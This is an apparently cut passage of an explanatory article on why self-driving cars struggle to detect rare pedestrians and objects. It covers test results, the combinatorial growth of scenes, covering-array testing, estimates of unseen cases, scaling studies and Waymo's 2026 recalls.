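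The detectors missed people with bent elbows less often than people with straight arms. Bent elbows often mean that someone is carrying something, so the posture of a person carrying a Christmas tree is unlikely to make detectors miss them. The tree is probably a problem if it covers the person's legs, though the people in these images could have been behind anything, including parked cars and other pedestrians.

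### Loads, mobility aids and costumes

The closest test to the tree carrier used a dummy with an umbrella. Engineers in Canada ran track tests on 13 cars from model years 2019 to 2021. They first found the highest speed at which each car could reliably avoid a standard dummy, then changed the dummy's appearance and tried again at that speed. Each car faced only some of the variations. Five cars faced an adult dummy with a hat, dark jacket, bag and umbrella, and all five avoided it less often than the standard dummy.

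Two of those cars had avoided the dummy every time when it had the hat, jacket and bag but no umbrella, so the umbrella seems to have made the difference for them. The engineers concluded that changes to the silhouette mattered most and that the colour of clothing had no significant effect. This seems to conflict with the IIHS results, although reflective material at night changes more than colour.

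Testing each car at the limit of its ability makes small losses easy to see, but a car might have avoided the same dummy comfortably at a lower speed. Some cars also warned the driver earlier than usual and still hit the dummy, which suggests that the failure was not always in detection. An umbrella is smaller and more symmetrical than a Christmas tree, and it leaves the legs visible.

A newer dataset covers people with mobility aids, but there is no comparable road test. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal car park and annotated about 28,000 images. They divided the people into nine categories, such as someone resting on a walker or pushing an empty wheelchair. They trained seven detectors on part of the footage, and the best, YOLOX, reached a mean average precision of 49.5%. This score depends on how accurately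 a detector draws boxes and assigns categories, as well as how many people it finds, so it does not mean that YOLOX missed half of them.

The categories are also unusually fine-grained. When one volunteer pushed another, the annotators drew a box around each of them and a third around the pair, much like the three boxes in Zoox's patent application. A car mostly needs to detect people and predict roughly how they will move, so it could confuse several of these categories without harm.

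The test conditions were easier than a real street in some ways and different in others. The camera stood on a four-metre pole, and the volunteers were graduate students who did not use mobility aids. All three recording sessions took place on one day. The detectors had also trained on the same car park, whereas a robotaxi may first encounter a person using a walker on an unfamiliar street. Liu and colleagues made the dataset because they knew of no public one that showed a range of mobility aids outdoors in real conditions. This lack of data helps explain why there are so few figures.

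Detection of people in costumes has hardly been measured, and the accounts from Google and Waymo give no detection rates. At Google's 2015 Halloween event, children's costumes included a papier-mâché planet Jupiter with legs and a Minecraft character made of painted cardboard boxes, according to IndustryWeek's *Google's Self-Driving Cars Learn to Behave Around Children*. Google's software at the time sorted everything into pedestrian, cycle, vehicle or other, so it would have been useful to report how often it labelled the child in the Jupiter costume a pedestrian, and at what distance.

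Controlled tests of how costumes affect detection are hard to find, even for research models. It would not be difficult to have the same people walk the same route past the same sensors, first in ordinary clothes and then in costume. Until someone publishes such a test, the likely effect has to be inferred from related evidence. Children are harder to detect than adults, and hidden legs and altered silhouettes also make people harder to detect. A small child in a costume that covers the legs combines these difficulties, but their combined effect is unknown.

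### Objects outside the usual classes

*CODA* (Kaican Li, Kai Chen and colleagues, 2022) contains 1,500 real road scenes with nearly 6,000 unusual objects. Each object blocked the car's path or was about to, and was either outside the common classes or an unusual example of one of them.

Most of the scenes came from ONCE, a Chinese dataset of a million scenes. The team's software grouped the lidar points in each scene into objects and projected these onto the camera image. It then discarded any that looked like background or that an existing detector recognised as a common class. People checked the roughly 10% of scenes that were left and kept 1,057. The team selected the other 443 by hand from two smaller datasets, KITTI and nuScenes.

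The team made the ONCE scenes hard by design when it removed objects that a detector already recognised, so CODA's scores don't measure how often a car fails in ordinary traffic. The background filter also removed objects that overlapped heavily with vegetation, so it could have discarded a person behind a large Christmas tree before anyone looked at the image.

More than 90% of the objects belong to what the team calls novel classes, meaning that the detectors' usual training data has no label for them. Most of these objects would not surprise a driver. The majority are traffic cones, barriers and similar items, and a smaller number are dogs, strollers and wheelchairs.

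The team scored detectors by average recall, the share of objects found, averaged over increasingly strict thresholds for how closely the box must fit the object. The table compares two standard detectors with ORE, an "open-world" detector designed to mark objects outside its list of classes as unknown.

| Detector and training dataset | Own test data | CODA, all objects | CODA, novel classes |
|---|---|---|---|
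| RetinaNet, BDD100K | 40.4% | 12.8% | 9.7% |
| Faster R-CNN, SODA10M | 46.9% | 6.8% | Not scored |
| ORE (open-world), SODA10M | 59.7% | 8.3% | 3.4% |

RetinaNet's 12.8% was the best result of any detector on CODA as a whole. The figure is an average that includes very strict requirements for how closely a box must fit the object, so it does not mean that RetinaNet missed 87% of the objects. When a box only had to overlap the object by half, RetinaNet found 23.2% of them. That is still very low, especially as the figures for all objects ignore labels, so a detector that labelled a dog as a pedestrian got full credit if the box fitted.

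ORE is built on Faster R-CNN, so that is its fairest comparison. The open-world design raised average recall on CODA from 6.8% to 8.3%, a modest gain that also relied on additional labelled data. ORE did worse than RetinaNet on novel classes, but RetinaNet had trained on more labels, including some of CODA's novel classes, such as traffic signs. ORE had to find the same objects as unknowns, and it found 7.6% of them at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

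Detectors did better on unusual examples of common classes. The best one, Deformable DETR trained on BDD100K, found 63% of the odd-looking pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles at an overlap threshold of one half. The costumed child and the tree carrier would presumably count as unusual pedestrians, so 63% is more relevant to them than 12.8%.

The lidar software that had helped select the scenes found unusual objects better than the detectors did. On the KITTI scenes, which it had not helped select, it found 44.9% of the large unusual objects at 50% overlap, compared with 8.3% for Faster R-CNN. The software looks for anything solid that stands apart from its surroundings and doesn't need a class for what it finds.

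These figures are out of date for current systems. The standard detectors worked from single camera images, while a robotaxi also has lidar and a memory of earlier frames. Researchers have since also used CODA's images to test models that reason in language. But Peri's 2026 thesis still described many rare classes as unsolved in three-dimensional detection.

### Familiar objects in odd positions

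Two older experiments used objects that the models could already recognise and changed only their position or surroundings. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn and colleagues (2019) rendered 3D models of familiar things, such as a school bus, at many different angles. An image classifier that recognised these objects in their normal pose mislabelled them in 97% of all possible poses.

The researchers were looking for failures and sampled poses from every orientation. A school bus on the road is almost always upright, so nearly all of the 97% are views a car will never have. The exceptions, such as a vehicle lying on its side after a crash, are serious. Even then, a classifier that calls an overturned bus a snowplough makes a less dangerous error than a detector that reports an empty lane, and the experiment measured only classification errors.

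Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut objects out of one photograph and pasted them into another. In one example, they moved an elephant around a picture of a living room. At some positions the detector missed the elephant or mislabelled it. It also stopped detecting or relabelled ordinary objects elsewhere in the room, including some that the elephant did not touch.

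On a street, a similar effect could make a car worse at detecting an ordinary pedestrian near a strange object. However, pasting an object into an image leaves unnatural edges and lighting, which may account for part of the effect. Both experiments used models from before 2020, so the tests would need to be repeated on current detectors before the figures could be applied to them.

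## How fast do the combinations and interpretations multiply?

The IIHS tests varied clothing and street lighting, and the results depended on the combination of the two. Four outfits and three levels of lighting make 12 combinations, few enough to test them all. A real street has many more factors, and each one multiplies the number of combinations.

The number of different scenes a car can encounter is a separate problem from the number of ways to interpret a single scene its sensors have recorded. Engineers reduce the first problem by choosing which scenes to collect and test, and the second by giving the software rules or learned expectations about which interpretations make sense.

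### Different scenes

Suppose six factors describe a pedestrian carrying something. In this invented example, there are 40 outfits, 60 carried objects, 12 viewing angles, 8 postures, 6 lighting conditions and 5 degrees of occlusion, meaning how much of the person is out of sight behind something else. The number of combinations is the product:

40 × 60 × 12 × 8 × 6 × 5 = 6,912,000

The number of separate values is only the sum:

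40 + 60 + 12 + 8 + 6 + 5 = 131

As few as 60 images could include all 131 values, because each image shows one value of every factor and the longest list has 60 entries. Those 60 images would cover less than 0.001% of the combinations. Adding one more carried object adds 1 value and 115,200 combinations. Adding a seventh factor, such as ten kinds of background, adds 10 values and multiplies the number of combinations by ten.

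A detector that learned each factor separately might need only enough examples of each of the 131 values, while one that learned each combination as a separate pattern would need examples of all 6.9 million. Real detectors fall somewhere in between, and experiments on recombining known parts are meant to measure where.

Five degrees of occlusion is also too few. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) point out in *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* that the number of ways to hide an object is itself exponential. On a simple count, if each of six body parts is either visible or behind one of ten things, there are 11⁶ = 1,771,561 patterns for one person in one outfit and one posture.

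### Different readings of one scene

Now take a single scene in which the software has picked out three visible parts: legs, a torso and a tree. It has to decide which parts belong to the same object and then label each object. With the four classes in Uber's 2018 software (vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and other), the possible readings are:

| Number of objects | Ways to group the parts | Ways to label each grouping | Readings |
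|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4² = 16 | 48 |
| 3 | 1 | 4³ = 64 | 64 |
| Total | 5 | | 116 |

The three groupings with two objects are the ones that leave the legs, the torso or the tree on its own. In general, mathematicians write S(n, k) for the number of ways to split n parts into k groups, and call it a Stirling number of the second kind. With m labels, the number of readings is

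S(n, 1) × m + S(n, 2) × m² + … + S(n, n) × mⁿ

Adding a second pair of legs and a parked bicycle brings the scene to five parts. There are 1, 15, 25, 10 and 1 ways to split them into one, two, three, four and five groups respectively, or 52 groupings in total. If each group can take any of four labels, there are 4 + 240 + 1,600 + 2,560 + 1,024 = 5,428 readings. Ten parts would give about 305 million.

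The number of possible interpretations also grows with time. If the software chooses one of four labels for an object separately in each frame, one second of driving at 10 frames per second allows 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 different label sequences, even if the grouping never changes.

### How the readings shrink to a few

Almost all of these readings are absurd, and a few constraints rule them out. In the three-part scene, the legs and torso touch, with one above the other at the same distance from the car. If the software therefore treats them as one object, the tree is either part of that object, which allows 4 readings, or separate, which allows 16, for a total of 20. The legs are walking and have no wheels under them, so any object that includes them must be a pedestrian, which leaves 5 readings. A tree on its own is not a vehicle, pedestrian or bicyclist, so its label must be "other", which leaves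 2.

Both remaining interpretations include a person at the kerb, but they differ on whether the tree is part of the person's shape. Tracking can resolve most of what the planner needs to know about this. If the tree and the torso have moved at the same velocity for a second, the tree is not rooted in the ground. The planner should then expect the branches to move with the person, whether they are in the person's bounding box or a separate one.

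Physics also limits the label sequences, since a pedestrian does not turn into a vehicle from one frame to the next. If the software allows no changes, only 4 of the 1,048,576 sequences remain. If it allows at most one change, so that it can correct an early mistake, 4 + (9 × 4 × 3) = 112 remain. A softer rule applies a penalty for each change and picks the sequence with the best total score. The software can find that sequence without listing them all by keeping only the best one ending in each label after each frame. This takes 16 comparisons per step and 144 for the whole second. The number of interpretations is therefore a poor measure of computing work, though it indicates how many ways the software can be wrong.

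*Deep Nets* (Yuille and Liu, 2018), an opinion paper on the strengths and limits of neural networks for vision, describes two further ways to prune interpretations. The first is "explaining away". If a tree in front of a person accounts for the missing legs, their absence should not count against the label "pedestrian". The second is global consistency, which means rejecting a label for one part if it clashes with the rest of the scene. The paper's example is software that reads the distorted, overlapping letters of a CAPTCHA. It first proposes letters from the visible fragments, then accepts or rejects each one by checking it against the whole image.

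Pruning can remove the correct reading, as Uber's lane-following assumption did in the Tempe crash. Expectations learned from data can do the same. Wang and colleagues superimposed a guitar on a photograph of a monkey in the jungle, and a neural network labelled the monkey a human and the guitar a bird. They suggest that the network's training data included people with musical instruments and birds in jungles, but never a monkey with a guitar. The network was an early one, but any system that learns from data what is plausible may reject a correct reading.

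### Can a dataset ever be large enough?

Yuille and Liu argue that for many visual tasks, no dataset can be large enough to cover every combination. They imagine a graphics program that draws a single object using 13 parameters, such as the camera position, the lighting and the object's texture. With 1,000 possible values for each parameter, the program can produce 10³⁹ different images. A person who takes in 30 images a second sees about 10⁹ in a year, so seeing every image would take 10³⁰ years. Scenes with several objects that partly hide one another would add many more.

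Machine learning researchers usually train a model on one random sample and test it on another, a method that relies on both samples being representative. Yuille and Liu conclude that if the set of possible images is combinatorially large, no practical sample can represent it, so a model can score well on its test images and still fail on combinations that neither sample included. They suggest that testers look for the worst cases, as engineers look for the weak points of an aircraft, instead of measuring average performance.

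The arithmetic still holds, because datasets have grown a great deal since 2018 but not by a factor of 10³⁰. But the figure of 10³⁹ depends heavily on the choice of 1,000 values per parameter. Many neighbouring values would produce images that nobody could tell apart. With five values per parameter, the total falls to 5¹³, or about 1.2 billion, only slightly more than the number of images a person sees in a year.

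People can handle new combinations after seeing a tiny fraction of them. Yuille and Liu acknowledge this, and take it as evidence that a visual system needs to learn reusable parts and rules for combining them. So the count rules out a learner that needs an example of every combination, but it does not prove that learning from a finite dataset is impossible. Yuille and Liu thought it "highly unlikely" that the neural networks of 2018 could do without examples of every combination, but the count alone cannot support that claim about the networks.

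They also accept that the explosion doesn't affect every task. Medical images, for example, vary much less in context because the pancreas is always close to the duodenum, whereas a street has no such fixed layout.

### Why a car may not need all the combinations

Many factors do not change the right answer. A pedestrian is still a pedestrian in any of the 40 outfits and under any of the 6 lighting conditions. If a detector were completely unaffected by either, engineers would have only 60 × 12 × 8 × 5 = 28,800 combinations to consider. The IIHS tests give engineers reason not to assume this. But when a change should not affect the answer, they can still test the system on an altered image without having anyone label it again.

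Most combinations are also harmless. Someone in a strange outfit who is standing well back from the road needs no response from the car, and a wrong label does no harm if the car would have taken the same path with the right one. Many of the 6.9 million combinations will hardly ever occur. Yuille and Liu object that the few harmful combinations can be disastrous, and give the example of a baby sitting in the road, which driving datasets almost never contain. Knowing that most combinations are harmless does not help engineers find the harmful ones.

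A failure may depend on only a few factors at once, so testing may not need to cover every combination. For example, a detector that misses people carrying large objects in poor light will probably miss them in many different outfits and postures. One test with a large object in poor light could then reveal the problem, whatever the other factors are.

### Testing every pair

Combinatorial testing, a software engineering method, relies on this assumption. Testers choose a number t and build a list of tests, called a covering array, in which every combination of values of any t factors appears at least once. With t = 2, every outfit appears with every carried object, every object with every viewing angle, and so on, but the list need not include every outfit with every object at every angle.

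Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give the number of combinations to cover. For n factors with v values each, it is

C(n, t) × vᵗ

where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors out of n. When the factors have different numbers of values, testers multiply the numbers of values within each set of t factors and add up the results.

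Each scene in the pedestrian example has six factors, so it covers 15 pairs of values at once. But it covers only one of the 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs of outfit and carried object, so covering every pair takes at least 2,400 scenes. In general, covering every combination of values for any t factors takes at least as many scenes as the product of the lengths of the t longest lists of values.

| Factors covered together (t) | Combinations to cover | Scenes needed, at least |
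|---|---|---|
| 1 | 131 | 60 |
| 2 | 5,846 | 2,400 |
| 3 | 110,656 | 28,800 |
| 4 | 998,880 | 230,400 |
| 5 | 4,262,400 | 1,382,400 |
| 6 | 6,912,000 | 6,912,000 |

The reduction is large for pairs and triples, and it disappears as t approaches the number of factors. For Yuille and Liu's 13 parameters, covering every pair would take at least a million images, compared with 10³⁹ for every combination of all 13.

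How large t needs to be is an empirical question. Kuhn and colleagues cite a series of studies in which one or two parameters caused most software failures, and progressively fewer failures involved three or more. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019), in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, report that tests of 2-way to 4-way combinations can find over 90% of software failures. NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, a web page updated in June 2026, applies the idea to self-driving cars and says that nearly all failures involve no more than six factors, so testing all 5-way to 7-way combinations can provide high assurance. For software with hundreds of settings, this means far fewer tests than trying every combination. But the pedestrian example has only six factors, so covering all 6-way combinations means testing all 6.9 million.

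### What tests on neural networks show

Most of the evidence for the few-factors assumption comes from conventional software, where a particular pair of settings may trigger a faulty line of code. Neural networks don't have faulty lines of this kind, so researchers have had to test the assumption again on them.

Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues ran an early test on driving software in *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*. They tested three networks that predict a steering angle from camera images, using 19 road images and seven kinds of change, such as blur, brightness and rotation. For each image, they kept only the changes that, on their own, moved every network's steering by no more than 2.5 degrees. They then combined these changes so that every pair appeared in at least one test. One image needed 121 tests, and one network steered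 inconsistently in 29 of them and another in 95. Changes that stayed within the limit on their own therefore often caused inconsistent steering when combined. Because a single test could apply more than two changes, these failures do not show that a pair was enough to cause them.

*ComOpT* (2021), a tool that builds simulated traffic scenes in a similar way, found situations in which Baidu's Apollo driving software would hit pedestrians crossing the road. In a comparison that NIST lists, Klück and colleagues (2023) found that 3-way tests revealed every type of fault in their driving experiments, while random tests and automated searches sometimes missed some. These results concern how well the method finds faults in older systems. They do not show that few faults remain after testing.

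*TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) provides the best recent support for the assumption. It tested five models, including a YOLOv11 detector on driving scenes and a classifier of German traffic signs. The main experiment used three kinds of image change, each applied at one of five strengths or not at all, which makes 6³ = 216 combinations. *TestifAI* ran the 91 combinations with at most two changes and trained a small statistical model to predict accuracy on the 125 with all three.

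Across tests with three and four changes, the error in predicted accuracy was under 7% when averaged over groups of combinations. More than 90% of the individual estimates were within 10 percentage points of the measured accuracy, although this figure includes the 91 combinations used for training. For these models and changes, the effects of one and two changes largely determine average accuracy under three and four. The changes, such as brightness and scale, alter the whole image. A carried tree affects only one object, so its effect on accuracy may be different.

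### When a few factors are not enough

Average accuracy can also hide individual failures. In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) asked vision-language models questions about photographs. They paired 20 degraded versions of each photograph with 20 misspelled or badly formatted versions of its question, making 400 combinations. They then selected the questions that a model still answered correctly when each change was made alone. For two Qwen models, fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on these questions failed, but 26% to 29% of the questions failed in at least one combination. About 90% of the failed tests failed again when rerun, so chance explains little of the result.

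The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. *TestifAI* predicts how many images a model will get right under given conditions, while *M³-Test* measures whether a model can reliably answer a particular question under all of them. The second measure is more relevant to road safety because a crash involves a particular person in a particular scene. However, Wan and Wang's models answer questions rather than drive, and a car gets several chances to detect a pedestrian as it approaches.

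Pairwise testing did worse than two other ways of choosing tests in *M³-Test*. Wan and Wang treated the kind and strength of each change as separate factors, so 25 tests could cover every pair of values. On average, these tests found 53% of the vulnerable questions for one Qwen model and 57% for the other. Another 25 tests that started with the strongest changes found 65% and 68%. Tests ordered by where other models had failed found about 80% for both.

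The result also depends on what counts as a factor. If Wan and Wang had treated each degraded photograph and each altered question as one value, they would have had two factors with 20 values each. Covering every pair would then have required all 400 tests, which would have found every failure in the set. NIST's page describes a fatal crash as a combination of four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle. Someone else could merge the white truck and bright sky into "low contrast" and count three. A claim that failures involve at most six factors therefore means little until engineers have defined the factors.

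A covering array can miss a failure that needs more than t factors, as Tuncali and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a detector fails only for one outfit with one carried object seen from one angle. There are 28,800 such triples in the pedestrian example, and 2,400 scenes can include at most 2,400 of them, or one in twelve. The chance of including the failing triple is much better when the factors have few possible values. Posture, lighting and occlusion make only 240 triples, so the same 2,400 scenes could include each one ten times.

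Neural networks add a difficulty that conventional software mostly lacks. "Christmas tree" is one value on the list, but Christmas trees vary in shape and size, and a detector that handles one may miss another. Passing a single test with a tree in poor light is therefore weak evidence that the detector will handle other trees in poor light. The list may also leave out the factor that matters. If nobody included Christmas trees among the 60 carried objects, the tests could cover every pair without including a Christmas tree. Yuille and Liu accept that testing a few hazardous factors works where researchers have identified them, as with shiny or textureless surfaces for software that judges depth from two cameras. But they argue that such a short list is very hard to find for most visual tasks.

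### Measuring the training data

Engineers can apply the same counts to training data to find which combinations are missing. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with four factors that have two values each. There are C(4, 2) × 2² = 24 possible pairs of values, and their small set of examples contains 19, so its pairwise coverage is 79%. The calculation also shows which five pairs are missing. Gladisch and colleagues (2020) used this approach on vision datasets to identify what to collect next.

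The effect of better coverage on a model's performance is less clear. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) found a correlation between coverage and test error, but only on images of handwritten digits, which are far simpler than street scenes. Coverage also doesn't measure how often each combination appears, so one example of a person with a tree counts as much as a thousand. In *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (2025), Lanus, Lee and colleagues examined that imbalance in a pilot study with several classical machine learning methods. Performance sometimes rose and sometimes fell as the data became more uneven, and adding more data did not always correct the effect.

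## Can more driving cover the rare cases?

A covering array can include only the cases engineers have thought to list, but a fleet of cars that drives far enough will also meet cases nobody listed, such as people carrying Christmas trees. The distance needed depends on the shape of the tail, meaning how many kinds of rare encounter there are and how often each one occurs.

### Two worlds with the same number of surprises

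A company that records only how often its cars meet something rare can't tell how many kinds of rare encounter there are. As an invented example, suppose a car has one rare encounter every 10,000 miles. If there are 10,000 equally common kinds, a fleet meets each kind once per 100 million miles on average. If there are 1,000,000 kinds, it meets each one once per 10 billion miles.

Suppose the fleet drives 200 million miles, which brings about 20,000 rare encounters in either world. It should meet any given kind twice in world A and 0.02 times in world B. If encounters happen independently and at a steady rate, the probability that the fleet has not yet met a given kind is

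P(not met) = e^(−m)

where m is the expected number of meetings. This comes to e^(−2) = 13.5% in A and e^(−0.02) = 98% in B. All the kinds within a world are equally common, so these are also the chances that the next rare encounter will be of a kind the fleet has never met.

| After 200 million miles | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds met at least once | 8,647 | 19,801 |
| Share of rare encounters that are of a new kind | 13.5% | 98% |
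| Miles between encounters with a new kind | 73,900 | 10,200 |
| Total miles needed to cut the new share to 0.1% | 691 million | 69 billion |

The fleet in world B has encountered more than twice as many kinds but is still much less prepared for the next one. Even if engineers could fix each kind completely after one encounter, the fleet's cars would encounter an unfixed kind every 10,200 miles, hardly better than the initial 10,000.

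Koopman (2018) used a similar pair of examples in slides for a NASA workshop. He assumed that a car meets an unsafe surprise every million miles and that a company tests for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, the company encounters each one about ten times and can, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, it encounters only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

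Koopman calls this limit the heavy tail ceiling. His blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety simply by driving, finding failures and fixing them. This conclusion depends on the tail being heavy, and his slides put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The consequences of each kind of tail can be calculated, but the calculation doesn't establish which kind real roads have.

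### Estimating how much is still unseen

A company can estimate this from its own records. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, needs only two counts:

share of encounters that will be of a new kind ≈ (kinds met exactly once) / (all encounters so far)

To see why the method works, suppose there are K equally common kinds, each with m expected encounters. The expected number of kinds met exactly once is K × m × e^(−m), and the expected total number of encounters is K × m. Dividing the first by the second gives e^(−m), the same share as before. In world A, about 2,707 of the 20,000 encounters (13.5%) would be the only one of their kind, compared with about 19,604 (98%) in world B. The method also works when some kinds are more common than others, as they surely are on real roads, because the same cancellation holds when the terms for all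 the kinds are added up.

The estimate is informative only after a fair amount of driving. After 2 million miles, a fleet would have had about 200 rare encounters, nearly all of them new in either world. By 20 million miles, the new share would be about 82% in A and still 99.8% in B, a difference that is easy to detect.

A harder problem is deciding what counts as a kind. If engineers record "person with a 1.9-metre tree" and "person with a 2.1-metre tree" as different kinds, almost every encounter will be the only one of its kind, and any road will look like world B. If they record both as "person carrying something", the same road will look more like world A. Two encounters belong together if learning to handle one also teaches the model to handle the other, so the useful grouping depends on the software.

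The counts also leave out encounters the software failed to detect. If it mistakes a child in a costume for a bush and the car drives on without incident, nobody may log the encounter. Encounters can also come in clusters, as when several cars drive into the same roadworks on one evening. Counting each car separately would make that kind of case look familiar after a single event.

### Why one example may not be enough

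The two-world calculation optimistically assumes that encountering a problem once is enough to fix it. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue that rare cases also take disproportionately long to learn. Both work at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

In the simplified model, 90% of the training examples belong to one common type with two equally correct answers, as when a driver could reasonably pass an object on either side. The training data record only the answer the driver chose. The other 10% of examples are spread over many rare types, each with one correct answer.

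A rare type with probability p comes up about pT times in T training steps, and each time it moves the relevant part of the network in the right direction. The common examples move that part at random, because their recorded answers amount to coin tosses. Random movements partly cancel, so they add up to only about √(T/d), where d is the number of input dimensions. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

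pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td)

For the network to learn the rare type reliably, this ratio must exceed some constant, so T has to grow in proportion to 1/(dp²). Learning a type that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many steps. Each kind in world B is a hundred times rarer than each kind in world A, so learning it would take 10,000 times as many.

The derivation covers a network with one hidden layer and a basic training method. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deep networks do worse, but they offer no experimental support, and their company sells an alternative to collecting more data. The result also assumes that rare cases are as rare in the training data as on the road, but engineers can change how often they appear in the training data. By the same formula, making a rare type ten times more common there cuts the number of steps to a hundredth.

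### Searching the fleet for similar cases

Engineers can make a rare case more common in the training data through targeted collection. They start with a known failure and build a search for recordings that resemble it. They run the search across the fleet, have people label the matches, retrain the model and test it again.

Tesla's work on stop signs made the method well known. Around 2020 Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, said the company's network missed some signs, such as those partly covered by leaves. Tesla had customers' cars detect similar signs and send back images, which it used to retrain the network.

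Engineers can now search driving footage for rare cases by describing them in ordinary language. *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of unusual driving scenes, used a prompt to have Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rate 30-second front-camera clips, viewed at one frame per second, from 1 to 10 for their value as rare cases. Under the prompt's rules, a clip is valuable only if something unusual clearly changed what the car did, for instance by making it brake or wait.

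A change in behaviour is good evidence that something mattered if a person was driving. But if software was driving, this rule can miss cases where the software should have reacted but didn't. If the car passed a costumed child without reacting, for example, the clip would get a low score, even though engineers need to find failures like this.

Every search has to start from a failure that someone has already noticed or a good guess about what might fail. The driving must also contain enough matches. If leaves cover a stop sign once every 100,000 miles, 100 million miles of driving contain about 1,000 examples. In world A, the 200 million miles contain about two examples of each rare kind, and collecting 1,000 would take 100 billion miles. Targeted collection therefore suits cases that are uncommon but not extremely rare.

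A broader query such as "a person carrying something large" would find many more examples. These would help with the Christmas tree only if a model trained on ladders and mattresses also handles trees. Engineers can also generate artificial examples, but these have to be realistic enough for the model to learn from.

### What scaling studies have measured

A scaling study trains similar models on increasing amounts of data or computation and fits a curve to the results. The largest published one for driving comes from Waymo. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers and trained 84 models to predict how road users would move. The prediction error fell with the amount of computation C roughly as

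L(C) = aCᵇ + L∞

where b is negative and L∞ is a floor that the error approaches but does not cross. To use a given amount of computation most efficiently, the team had to increase the model size and the data together. Ten times the computation called for a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many training examples.

Larger models also failed less often in simulated driving. The team picked the simulated scenes for being interesting and varied, so this is some evidence that the gains extend beyond routine driving. But failures included making much more or much less progress than the human driver, as well as collisions, and the team did not report rare cases separately. It found different rates of improvement for cars, pedestrians and cyclists, but all three are common.

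The floor could exist because human behaviour is partly unpredictable. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect other causes, including the size of the dataset and the limited scene description their models received. That description consisted of positions, speeds and box sizes, so the models never had to recognise anything in an image.

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), mostly at the chipmaker NVIDIA, trained a simple model that takes in camera images on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving. They measured how far the car's predicted position three seconds ahead was from its actual position. The table gives their estimates of how much more data the model would need to improve on its result at 8,192 hours.

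| Reduction in error | Additional driving data needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 4,000 hours |
| 3% | about 29,000 hours |
| 5% | about 273,000 hours |

The fitted curve levels off about 7% below the error the model had already reached, so if the fit is right, no amount of extra driving would reduce the error by 10%. Naumann and colleagues add that their curves tended to underestimate how much data was needed.

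They also report results by manoeuvre, which is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing rare cases with the average. Lane keeping made up 91.8% of the data and lane changes 3%. Going by the fitted curves, the error fell by about 42% for lane keeping but only about 30% for lane changes between the smallest and largest datasets.

The size of the network explains some of this. A larger network needed 64% less data to match the smaller one's result for lane keeping and 78% less for lane changes, so the rarer manoeuvre gained more. Lane changes still make up 3% of driving, which makes them very common compared with a person carrying a tree.

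Better predictions did not always lead to better driving. In simulated motorway tests with little traffic, the distance the car covered before leaving the road levelled off at about 1 km after 256 hours of training data. Naumann and colleagues partly attribute this to imitation. A model that copies good drivers has few examples of how to recover after drifting out of position, so small errors can build up. The system was deliberately simple, and a robotaxi would do far better.

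Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained small classifiers, called probes, to read from a driving model's internal state where it predicted nearby vehicles would go. With more training data, the model they had trained to imitate human drivers became better at ignoring distant vehicles. The improvement was large for vehicles going straight and much smaller for those turning or reversing. In near-collisions, the models they examined still identified the dangerous vehicle too late. When the researchers corrected a mistaken prediction inside a model, its planned path became safer, so the late predictions seem to affect safety.

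These models were far smaller than a commercial system and dealt only with vehicles. They learned from at most about 90,000 scenes, and the imitation model improved little after 20,000. But the result fits Naumann and colleagues' finding that adding more data with the usual mix of scenes helps most with ordinary driving.

Changing the mix of driving data seems to help more than collecting more of it. According to Baniodeh and colleagues, a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues used 30,000 hours of driving in 23 types of scenario and achieved significant gains by increasing the share of rare ones. This supports targeted collection, at least for scenarios engineers can already name. None of these studies measured whether detection of children in costumes or trees being carried improves as fast as the average.

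### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Waymo's recalls publicly document mistakes that a large driverless fleet has made repeatedly. The table covers five recalls. The problem behind the earliest, from December 2025, was still causing trouble a year later.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | What was unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | About 3,000 | Passed stopped school buses | Nothing, except that the bus's lights and stop arm change the rule |
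| May 2026 | About 3,800 | Entered flooded roads | A familiar road under water |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Familiar cones and signs in a temporary layout |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Drove in closed freeway lanes | Much the same |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | A familiar person whose order still applied when out of sight |

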